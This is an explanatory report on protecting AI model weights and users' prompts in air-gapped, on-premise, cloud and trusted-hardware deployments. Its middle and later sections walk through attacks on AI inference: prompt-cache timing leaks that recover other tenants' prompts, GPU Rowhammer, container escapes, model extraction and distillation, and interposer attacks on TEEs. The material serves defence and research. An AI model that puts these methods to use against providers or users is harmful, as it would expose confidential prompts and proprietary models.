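This check offers little protection if the expected value travels on the same drive, because someone who replaced the software could replace the value too. Staff should obtain the expected value separately, or check a digital signature from the supplier. The connected computer and the drive also need strict protection, since they are now the most practical way in for malicious software.

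An organisation can bring in a new open model by the same route, and should test it on a separate machine before moving it to the main system.

Google also makes a smaller air-gapped appliance in a case with handles and wheels. The customer is responsible for several operating tasks, such as updates and monitoring. Staff transfer the update files to a laptop and apply them from there, according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*. The handles make the appliance easier to steal than a rack in a locked room, so its owner has to plan for loss much as they would with a laptop.

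An air gap makes slow patching less dangerous, but it also makes it more likely, because someone has to download, check and carry the files for each update. A known flaw may remain for weeks, during which an employee or visitor with access could exploit it. The protection also depends on everyone keeping the system disconnected, since a single laptop with a mobile connection could accidentally link it to the internet.

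With a proprietary model, the developer may also be unwilling to hand over a new version on a memory stick. Cirrascale offers Google's Gemini on a disconnected server and gives customers two ways to get a new version, Driggers told VentureBeat. The server can connect to Google briefly over a private line. If the customer never allows outside connections, Cirrascale removes and erases the server and delivers another with the new model. This keeps the system isolated, but the customer has to let a supplier's machine into the site and inspect it for every update.

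### Confidential weights in a customer's building

A developer that supplies a proprietary model to run on a customer's own servers puts one of its most valuable files in a building that someone else controls. The customer's administrators protect the customer's data, but they are also a threat to the developer. Like the owner of a phone, an administrator with full control of an ordinary server could take as long as they need to copy the model from storage or memory.

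*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, April 2026) describes two ways to run Gemini on a customer's premises. The "air-gapped" version is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies, while the "connected" version runs on the customer's own hardware.

In the connected version, the customer buys and maintains the machine, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. This reverses Apple's arrangement, in which Google holds the hardware. The machine must match a Google-certified configuration, with eight Nvidia H200 chips and six 2,800-watt power supplies. A Google technician installs the software on site.

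In Google's service, the model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which keep data encrypted even while the main processors and AI chips are processing it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google also uses remote attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of what software it is running. This requires a constant internet connection, according to Google Cloud's *How it works*. If the regular signal between the server and Google stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

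An administrator therefore cannot unplug the network cable and study the running model for a month. This protection also makes the customer depend on an internet connection. A long enough outage will stop the assistant even though its hardware is on the premises, and a firm that blocks every outgoing connection cannot use this version. Google states that all the customer's data stay on the premises, but the customer has to trust software that Google manages inside the customer's network. The customer's firewall could show how much data the server sends to Google, but not what the messages contain if they are encrypted.

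Google cannot check for a regular signal from a permanently disconnected server, so the server has to protect the model by itself. Cirrascale sells Gemini in both connected and fully air-gapped forms. Driggers says the weights exist only in the server's working memory and disappear when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, he says, the server shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

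These are a seller's statements about its own product, so a buyer should ask for independent tests. The buyer should also ask how often ordinary faults are misread as tampering, since a false alarm could leave a bank without its model until a replacement server arrived. If a power cut erases the weights, someone has to load them again, and the buyer should find out in advance how that works without a connection.

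Protecting the running model does not protect every copy of it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, which describes how to run a model inside protected hardware, leaves risks such as insecure backups of the weights outside its scope. The customer can also use the model's answers to train an imitation. The developer could look for signs of this in its own cloud, but if the prompts stay on the customer's premises, as the customer wants, the developer has to rely largely on the contract.

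## What exposure does cloud hosting add?

If the law firm rents its AI assistant from a cloud provider, it no longer has to patch a server. But it will share machines with the provider's other customers, and its documents will travel over the internet to computers that another company's staff control. The model's developer faces a different risk, because anyone who opens an account can query the model as often as the provider allows.

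### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

A cloud provider keeps costs down by serving many customers, or tenants, from the same machines and by avoiding repeated work. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can start answering. For each token, it calculates intermediate results that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 3,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are identical, so the inference server can store them temporarily in a cache and reuse them.

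*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes how a server finds text it has already processed. It divides each prompt into blocks, which are 16 tokens long in the inference server vLLM, and calculates a label for each block with a hash function *H*:

*h₀* = *H*(block 0), *hⱼ* = *H*(*hⱼ₋₁*, block *j*)

Each label depends on the block's text and on the previous label, so two labels match only if the prompts are the same up to that point. The formula does not include the sender's identity.

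Suppose the law firm's opponent has a copy of a confidential draft agreement and wants to know whether anyone is working on it.

1. The firm sends the agreement to the cloud assistant. The server processes it and stores the results.
2. A few minutes later, the opponent sends the same agreement from another account and asks for an answer of just one token.
3. The server finds matching labels and skips most of the calculation, so the answer arrives sooner.
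4. The opponent compares this time with the time for random text of the same length. A clearly faster answer means that someone sent the agreement recently.

The opponent does not learn who sent the agreement, although this is easy to guess if only two firms have it. The text also has to match from the first token, so the opponent must know any standing instructions that come before the agreement. The opponent's own request puts the agreement in the cache, so a fast answer to a second request would not prove that someone else had sent it.

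In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services for this leak in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account sent a prompt up to 25 times, and then another account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for completely new ones. They counted a difference as evidence of the leak only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

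Eight services cached prompts, and at seven of them a prompt from one customer sped up the answer to a customer at another organisation. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations.

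### From confirming a guess to reading a prompt

Gu and colleagues could check whether someone had sent a known text, but they could not work out an unknown one because their timings were not precise enough to detect a single extra token in the cache.

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got around this by observing the order of the answers instead of their speed. They attacked SGLang, which can prioritise waiting requests with the longest match in the cache. Suppose the attacker knows that someone's prompt begins "Imagine you are". A language model on the attacker's computer suggests likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the". The attacker sends these candidates between two groups of dummy requests, which all read "Imagine you are %".

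The server has just processed the first dummies, so the rest match the cache for four tokens. If the victim wrote "Imagine you are an IT expert", the candidate "an" also matches for four tokens, and its answer arrives between those of the first dummies and the rest. The wrong candidates match for only three tokens, so the server processes them last. The attacker adds "an" to the known text and starts on the next word.

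| What the attacker already knew | What the attacker wanted | Complete recoveries | Average number of candidates sent per prompt, by type of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt | 81% | 1,502 to 4,843 |
| The template | The details the user had filled in | 99% | 948 to 3,115 |
| The user's input and the model's answer | The template | About 93% | 1,298 to 4,641 |

Templates make the attack much more dangerous because the attacker can target the private details directly. With one health template, the attacker needed 60 requests to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height. Unusual wording makes the attack harder. Without prior knowledge, the attacker fully recovered only 56 of the 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace, which contained emojis and typing errors.

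These laboratory results come from one graphics processor (GPU) and a single simulated victim. In another test, the attacker recovered less of each prompt once more than 200 simulated users were active, because those users' requests pushed older text out of the cache. In a large cloud, the attacker's requests might also go to a different GPU from the victim's, a problem Wu and colleagues left for later work. They reported the flaw to SGLang's developers and to OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By publication, ByteDance had acknowledged the leak, and Wu and colleagues were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

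### Hiding the leak or separating the customers

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay answers to cached prompts so that they take as long as answers to uncached ones. The provider would still save computing power, but customers would no longer get faster answers.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show why this is not enough. When a server skips work on one request, it starts the next one sooner. An attacker can send small requests just before and after the suspect text and measure when they finish. Sun and Xiao tested this on one server while replaying real traffic at up to half its capacity. With a single attempt, the attacker could tell almost perfectly whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, answering "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often when it was there than when it was not. For texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens, each attempt took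 between 20 and 176 requests, too few for ordinary rate limits to stop the attack.

The safer remedy is to separate the customers. Sun and Xiao report that commercial APIs now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. In vLLM, an operator can do this with a salt, an extra value that goes into the first label. If each customer has a different salt, the same text produces different labels.

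This fails when several customers reach the provider through one account. Many people use relays, services that forward requests to several AI companies and send a single bill. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source relay programs. By default, none gave each customer a separate identity at the AI provider, and in all five, one customer could detect another's prompts. Detecting them did not require timing the responses, because the providers report how many input tokens came from the cache.

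Sun, Cai and colleagues found the leak for 12 of 28 popular proprietary models on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. One model showed no leak on the route they tested, and they had no clear result for the other 15. On one route, the leak appeared in all five trials that used OpenRouter's own access to the provider, but in none of the five where each customer supplied their own key. A customer with confidential prompts can therefore avoid the problem by using a separate account with the provider. The researchers recovered eight consecutive words they had planted, but each was one of only four possible words, and they found no reliable way to recover arbitrary text from a commercial service.

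The cost of keeping customers' caches separate depends on what they send. Gu and colleagues expected it to be low, since strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. That is less true of AI agents, whose prompts often start with thousands of tokens of identical public instructions. In Sun, Cai and colleagues' model of such traffic, complete separation made processing 2.3 to 3.1 times as expensive as sharing everything. Sharing only the public instructions added 1.7% to 2.5% to the cost. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) also supports selective sharing, reporting up to 2.66 times the throughput of designs that isolate caches more strictly.

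An on-premise server can have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Law firms sometimes have to keep two teams apart because their clients' interests conflict. If both teams use one server with a shared cache, a lawyer on one team could test whether the other team had worked on a particular document. The requirement to keep users' prompts separate therefore makes sense for both on-premise servers and the cloud, but only the cloud exposes prompts to people outside the organisation.

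### Faults and escapes on shared hardware

Some cloud customers rent part of a machine and run their own software on it. An attacker who does this has many more means of attack than one who can only use a chat window.

One method is Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. A program that accesses certain rows very rapidly can disturb the charges in nearby rows and flip bits there, even if it has no permission to change that data. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated that this attack could make AI models less accurate on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU that is also available in the cloud.

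A single flipped bit can make one of a model's weights large enough to overwhelm the rest of the calculation. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 0.5 becomes 32,768 if the most significant bit of its exponent flips.

NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory as a defence against Rowhammer. This memory stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. But the results in *GPUThor* (2026) show that error correction is not a secure defence, and its attack caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier ones. *GPUThor* also reports that other researchers have used Rowhammer on GPUs to gain control of the whole system. All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU. Someone who can only send prompts usually cannot control which rows of memory the chip accesses, or how fast.

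Attackers can also exploit flaws in the software that keeps customers apart. Cloud companies often run each customer's program in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. Containers on one machine share its operating system. In May 2025, the security company Wiz reported a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious container could take full control of the machine it ran on. On shared hardware, the attacker could then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on that machine. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and published a fix in July. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA warned that attackers could also use the flaw to shut down services.

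The malicious code arrives inside the container, so keeping the machine off the internet would not have prevented this attack. An organisation with its own server is also vulnerable if it runs a container from an untrustworthy source. But it can choose which containers to run, while a cloud company that rents out GPUs has to run whatever its customers bring. Wiz, which had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, advises cloud companies to add a stronger barrier than containers, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

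### Copying a model through its answers

The developer's main concern is that customers can use a model's answers to copy it. Early research recovered pieces of the model itself. Gu and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, in which Carlini and colleagues (2024) used the numerical scores that some APIs returned along with the text. The method relies on the last step of a language model, which multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, by a matrix of weights, *W*, to give every possible token a score:

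scores = *Wh*

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its final layer, the matrix *W*, has *d* = 4,000 columns. Each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but every list is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 columns. If an attacker collects 5,000 varied lists, only 4,000 of them will be linearly independent, which reveals *d*. The lists also reveal *W*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The attack recovers only the final layer, and a provider can make it much harder by returning fewer scores or none.

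Distillation requires only a model's answers. A company sends many prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights but may acquire many of the same skills. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They say the companies spread their requests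 across official APIs, cloud providers and relays, including a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the ministry also said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". The six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment (Shepard, 2026).

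The agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They complain that the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and disguised their access, and distillation being common does not rebut that complaint. Whoever is responsible, a provider will find it hard to protect its model because each request may look like one from a paying customer.

### What a rate limit can and cannot do

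Suppose an imitator needs 10 million answers and the provider limits each account to 10,000 requests a day. Collecting the answers through one account would take 1,000 days, by which time the model would be out of date, but an imitator with 1,000 accounts could collect them in one day.

CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a per-account limit low enough to stop these accounts would also have stopped many honest customers.

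A rate limit is still useful against a lone attacker, and it forces a larger one to obtain more accounts. To limit the larger attacker further, the provider has to recognise which accounts belong together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the agencies' advisory, including accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. The agencies also recommend stricter identity checks.

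Relays make it harder to detect who is copying a model, because a provider that sees a thousand people as one customer cannot easily tell them apart. Combining customers under one identity also causes the cache leak, so requiring relays to pass each customer's identity to the provider would help with both problems. However, it would also give the provider more information about people who may have chosen a relay for privacy.

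The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators, or switch these users to a weaker model without telling them. This could make the copied answers less valuable while giving the imitator little reason to open new accounts. However, an honest customer could trigger the same alarms. For example, if a law firm did so by taking out a new subscription and processing thousands of old contracts overnight, it would receive worse answers without knowing why. A provider should have strong evidence before using this method, and a way to correct mistakes.

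### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption protects a cloud assistant's answers on their way to the customer, but it does not hide their length. The usual methods add a constant amount to each message:

encrypted size = original size + constant

Many assistants send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Someone who can observe the connection, such as an internet company, a government or the operator of a café's wifi, can see the size of each message and the time between messages. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a study by Weiss and colleagues, who used the sizes to estimate the length of each token. They trained a model to guess the text from those lengths, and it reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%.

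In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 cloud models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to tell the two groups apart using only the size and timing of the encrypted messages, and tested it on versions of the question left out of the training data.

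Sensitive conversations are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms would produce far more false alarms than correct identifications. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well the observer would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the observer could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Finding more would often mean many false alarms. For OpenAI's o1-mini, if the observer found half of the target conversations, only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

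The estimate of no false alarms is uncertain because an error too rare to appear among fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions could still occur many times in a million conversations. The researchers also tested only one topic and single questions. However, the attack improved with more training data, and a long conversation would give an observer more information.

Providers can add random padding to each message, send several tokens at a time or mix in fake messages. Each method reduced the attack's accuracy by only a few percentage points on the models McDonald and Bar Or used for comparison. They still judged that padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several did not reply.

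This exposure depends on the route the data take. An assistant that runs entirely on a phone sends no such traffic. If the firm runs the model in its basement, an outside observer sees nothing while the lawyers are in the office, but a lawyer who connects from a hotel sends similar messages over the internet.

### What the provider's staff or a court could reach

Encryption in transit ends at the provider's servers. Unless the service uses hardware designed to keep the provider out, the servers have to handle prompts in readable form. An employee with sufficient access, or an intruder who steals that employee's password, could then read the law firm's documents while the model is processing them.

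Data remains at risk for as long as the provider keeps a copy. A provider may keep conversations so that users can return to them, logs so that engineers can find faults, and samples for investigating abuse. Intermediate results in a prompt cache can also remain for about five minutes to 24 hours, according to Sun and Xiao. The firm should ask what the provider stores, for how long, and which employees can open it. A contract can limit all of this, but the firm usually cannot check for itself that the provider complies.

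A court can order a provider to hand over the records it holds, and may order it to preserve records that it would otherwise delete. If the firm keeps its conversations on its own server, the court would normally have to send the order to the firm, which could object that communications with clients are confidential. If the provider holds them, the order may go to the provider instead, and depending on the country and the type of order, the firm might not hear about it in time to object, or at all. A provider with offices or data centres abroad may also have to obey foreign courts.

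The most reliable protection is for the provider not to keep the data, since neither a thief nor a court can obtain old records that no longer exist. However, a long history of prompts makes it easier to find imitators and other abusers. A provider can reduce this conflict by keeping only the number and timing of requests, which are enough to detect several of the signs that the US agencies list.

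### What the cloud protects better

Most attacks on cloud services do not steal the model's weights. A customer who distils a model gets only an imitation, and lacks the physical access that a phone's owner has. The main exception is an attack that breaks out of a container on a machine holding other customers' models.

Keeping the weights in a few well-guarded places also makes those places attractive targets. Google's security researchers have warned that hackers increasingly go after proprietary models and source code, CNN reports. But a provider can afford specialist guards and engineers for a handful of data centres, which no developer can do for millions of phones.

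Cloud hosting also makes abuse easier to notice, because a provider can recognise a pattern across thousands of accounts. OpenAI's padding, like Microsoft's repair of Copilot, spared customers from updating their own servers. But customers depend on the provider to act. If a self-hosted assistant leaked information in the same way, its administrator could change the software or stop sending answers piece by piece. Customers of a provider that declined to fix the problem can try to turn off streaming, or they can move to another service.

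## Can secure hardware give the same protection in all three environments?

Encrypting a model's file does not stop an administrator from reading the weights in memory while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep that memory secret too. Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software is running inside the TEE before they send it a secret.

Together, these techniques offer the best chance of making the requirement to "protect confidential weights" mean the same thing on a phone, on an office server and in the cloud. So far they protect weights best in a guarded data centre. They protect less on a machine held by a customer the developer does not trust, and on a phone they often cover only part of the model.

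### From start-up to a decrypted model

Suppose a developer wants to run a confidential model on a server it does not control. It sends the model encrypted and withholds the key until the server has completed the following steps.

1. Measured start-up: before each piece of software runs, the machine calculates its hash and adds it to a running record.
2. Signed report: the chip signs the record with a private key that should never leave the hardware. The report also includes a random number that the developer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report, and a public key that the protected area has just created.
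3. Check: the developer verifies the signature and compares the record with the value that the approved software should produce.
4. Release of the key: if everything matches, the developer encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report. Only the protected area has the private key that can open it.
5. Decryption: software inside the protected area decrypts the model and starts answering requests.

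The record in the first step is a chain of hashes:

*mₖ* = *H*(*mₖ₋₁*, software *k*)

Each value depends on the one before it, so a change to any piece of software changes the final value. Measuring only records which software started. Secure boot, a related safeguard, blocks software that lacks an approved signature from starting.

| Step | Whom the developer has to trust |
|---|---|
| Measured start-up | The chip maker, whose built-in code takes the first measurement |
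| Signed report | The chip maker, to certify only genuine chips, and whoever holds the machine, not to extract the signing key |
| Check | Whoever supplies the expected value, and the people who reviewed the software behind it |
| Release of the key | Its own staff, or any service that releases keys on its behalf |
| Decryption | The chip maker, for the isolation, and the authors of the software inside the protected area |

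The law firm could use the same steps before sending a confidential document to a cloud, with its own computer doing the checking and the document as the secret. The firm and the model's developer could both demand a report from the same server, since each has information to protect from the server's administrators.

A correct report identifies the software but does not show that the software is free of flaws. Approved software that writes prompts to an unprotected log will still pass the check. Prompt injection works as well inside a protected area as outside it, because the malicious instructions arrive as ordinary input.

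### What ETSI asks of an AI server

ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) applies these ideas to AI servers in data centres and at edge sites. Designers of phones and embedded devices may also use it after adapting it to the devices' resources and security needs. ETSI concentrates on larger machines because they have enough power and computing capacity for elaborate protections. These machines also often serve several tenants at once, which creates additional threats.

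Much of the stronger protection is only a recommendation ("should") and not a requirement ("shall").

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Secure boot | Verifying the model's integrity before it answers requests |
| Stored models and data | Confidentiality | Separate keys for each tenant, and decryption only on designated hardware |
| Data in use | A secure, isolated environment | A protected connection between the main processor and the AI chip |
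| Shared AI chips | Resources that only one tenant can use, up to a set quota | Isolation by hardware instead of software |

ETSI recommends that each tenant manage its own keys. If the provider kept one key for everybody, a single theft would expose all the customers' models. ETSI also recommends making it difficult for one tenant to infer that another exists. The cache-timing attacks on cloud services would undermine this. The most important protection is worded less clearly. ETSI introduces the list of tenant protections with "should", but this item says that no tenant "shall" be able to reach another's content, so an assessor could reasonably ask which word takes priority.

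The rules for shared AI chips are firmer. If two companies each rent half of a GPU, each must have computing capacity and memory that the other cannot use, and neither may exceed its quota. The recommended approach reserves parts of the hardware for each company instead of letting them take turns on the same parts. This gives some protection if the software separating the companies fails, as it did with the flaw Wiz found in NVIDIA's toolkit.

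Hardware-bound decryption uses a key unique to one AI chip, much like the device-bound encryption that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends. ETSI considers this especially useful at edge sites, where a provider may worry about its intellectual property. But someone who steals the whole machine also gets the chip that can decrypt the file, so the machine still needs controls on who can start it and what software it runs.

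A large model runs mostly on an AI chip, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed. In an annex, ETSI describes how to combine the two into one protected area. The main processor measures and sets up its own protected area, then sends the AI chip a request to do the same. The chip returns its measurements, which the main processor verifies before it sends any data. According to ETSI, only the owner of the combined area can then use it, and even the administrators of the operating system and the virtual machines cannot.

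This procedure is informative, so a designer can meet the specification without following it. Remote attestation appears in the requirements only in an example of how to implement secure boot. A platform could therefore comply without giving a distant developer the signed report they need before releasing a key. Encrypting the link between the two chips is also optional, because the designer may isolate it instead. That could be enough in a locked data centre, but isolation by software would not stop someone from attaching a probe to the link.

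Annex F matches rules in ETSI's AI baseline, EN 304 223, to protections in the specification. The rules on sensitive data are matched to the protections for models in storage, in transit and in use, and the rules on access and separate development environments to access control and chip isolation. This helps a System Operator show an auditor which part of the platform supports which rule. But under the annex, the platform only "should" comply with the matching clauses, even where the baseline makes the rule compulsory.

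Some of ETSI's mappings from provisions to services are also loose. ETSI maps a provision on the end of a system's life to a service that records a model's ingredients, such as its training data. Those records help to trace a model but do not delete it. ETSI also assigns the role of System Operator to the platform itself, although the baseline gives this role to an organisation. The annex leaves the organisation to decide who is responsible for the machine.

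### Letting a phone check the cloud

Apple and Google both use secure hardware to process phone users' requests in data centres. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the secret to protect is the user's prompt, so the user's device checks the server. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. If Apple wanted to add a program that copies prompts, it would have to list that program where outside researchers could find it.

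Apple publishes the software of every production version of Private Cloud Compute and the source code of some components. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment* (2024) describes tools that let researchers start a release on a simulated server on their own Mac, modify it and look for faults. Researchers can also check that the public list of releases is consistent. For the version in Google's data centres, Apple has promised access to real servers in a research mode and rewards for people who find flaws. Apple and Google also built open-source software for the layer beneath the virtual machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

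When Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, the phone relied on Google to do most of the checking. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review that Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group, trace the sequence:

1. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software or settings.
2. Google's Keystore service holds the matching private key, and decrypts for a server only if it has an authorisation token.
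3. Borg Prime, which coordinates tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.
4. The server passes the request to others that Borg Prime has also approved, over encrypted connections.

A rogue administrator at Google should be unable to read the request, even one who controls many servers. But Google as a whole could still read it by having Borg Prime approve a modified server. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model, and any practical AI chip has to work on readable data. In theory, the problem could be avoided by fully homomorphic encryption, which calculates on encrypted data, or by splitting each calculation among several companies so that none sees the real data. However, running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks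 these methods can handle.

The whole review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD-based computing platform or the phone apps. The reviewers found, among other things, that under particular conditions an attacker might be able to identify users from the timing of messages through the relay that hides their internet addresses. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match requests to people.

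At first, outsiders could see only hashes of Google's server software. A hash can confirm that a server runs the same program an auditor examined, but it doesn't show what the program does. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published a tamper-proof public record of the software and the results of another audit. Google also says devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data, which would bring its design closer to Apple's.

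| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server | The user's device | Google's internal services in the 2025 design, with checks by the device announced in 2026 |
| What outsiders can examine | Published software, some source code and a simulated server | Hashes from 2025, and a public software record from 2026 |
| Which hardware makers users have to trust | Apple in its own data centres; Intel, NVIDIA and Google in Google's | AMD for ordinary processing and Google for the AI chips |

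Apple uses several hardware makers in Google's data centres. For any component that could leak user data, it requires evidence backed by at least two independent makers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to fool a phone. Apple also keeps a permanent list of every piece of Google's hardware in the service, to make it harder to slip in an altered machine.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if a government orders Google to do something that Apple would have resisted. If the protections work, Google has no readable prompts to hand over, and the servers don't keep old prompts. A government could still order a company to change the system. Apple's public list would make a software change easier to notice, but would help less against a secret change to a chip.

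Google's service originally kept no data after a task ended. The company now plans an encrypted memory that lasts between sessions, with keys held only on users' devices. When a user makes a request, the protected area will decrypt the memory, use it, save anything new and encrypt it again. Someone who steals the stored data will also need a key from the user's device to read it. But an attacker who breaks into the protected area while it is working could find months of personal history instead of a single question.

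### What the protection costs

Encrypting memory and the connection to the AI chip takes time. But a language model's weights can stay on the chip between requests, so mainly prompts and answers have to cross the connection. A prompt of 3,000 tokens is about 12 kilobytes of text, while the weights of even a modest model fill several gigabytes. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, found that most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and that the slowdown almost disappeared with larger models and longer texts.

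Google claims a "near-zero" performance penalty for the TPU 8tx, a confidential AI system it announced in November 2026. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that key security details remain unpublished, so customers cannot yet judge exactly what protection they would get. Google chose an AMD processor to run the system even though it makes its own, and TechRadar suspects this is because Google's audited security software works only with AMD and Intel designs.

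The limited choice of hardware also raises costs. According to InfoQ, Google has begun to offer confidential virtual machines with cheaper GPUs, but only as a preview. The price of the machine may therefore cost a small firm more than the loss of speed.

Chip makers also accepted weaker encryption to make the protected area larger. Intel's earlier version for personal computers could encrypt 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can encrypt up to a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel gave up some protection against people who can tamper with the memory or replay old data. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could exploit this change cheaply.

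### Reading a protected server with cheap equipment

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and one of its memory modules to record everything that passed between the two. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

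The data they recorded were encrypted, but the encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same place in memory always looked the same when encrypted. An attacker who recognises a repeated pattern can learn what it stands for without breaking the encryption. The researchers used this to steal the key that an Intel processor uses to prove that its attestation reports are genuine.

A processor makes this kind of signature with its permanent key *d* and a fresh secret number *k*:

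*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

Here *h* is a hash of the message, and *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large fixed number. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can solve the equation for *d* and then sign any message.

To use *k*, the processor divides it into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table in memory. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every table entry, then recovered *k* from a single signature by watching which entry the processor used for each piece. If the pieces were 4 bits long, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 look-ups would reveal a 256-bit number.

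An attacker needs to be able to open the server and also to administer it. A server of this kind has at least eight memory modules, and the interposer could monitor only one of the two channels on a single module. The researchers therefore had to change the operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through that channel, and then control the protected program closely enough to record the data at the right moment.

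Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and other universities, changes the traffic instead of only recording it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server checks its memory at start-up. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

| | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 for the module, according to KU Leuven |
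| Type of memory | DDR5, in newer servers | DDR4, in older servers |
| Method | Records encrypted data and recognises repeated patterns | Redirects protected addresses after start-up |
| Systems affected | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a program in a protected AMD virtual machine | Access to read and write protected memory on Intel machines |

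A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than one stolen document because it lets the attacker forge attestation reports. With such a key, Chuang and colleagues ran programs, including a chat interface for a language model, without any protection, yet the security checks passed. They also presented evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. A developer that relied on these reports would have released its model's key to a machine where the attacker could read everything.

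### Why the customer's building is different

Intel and AMD regard these attacks as out of scope. Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it said its memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access, and it does not plan to issue a CVE for the attacks. Intel repeated its position in its announcement on TEE.fail (2025), and SC Media reports that neither company intends to release mitigations.

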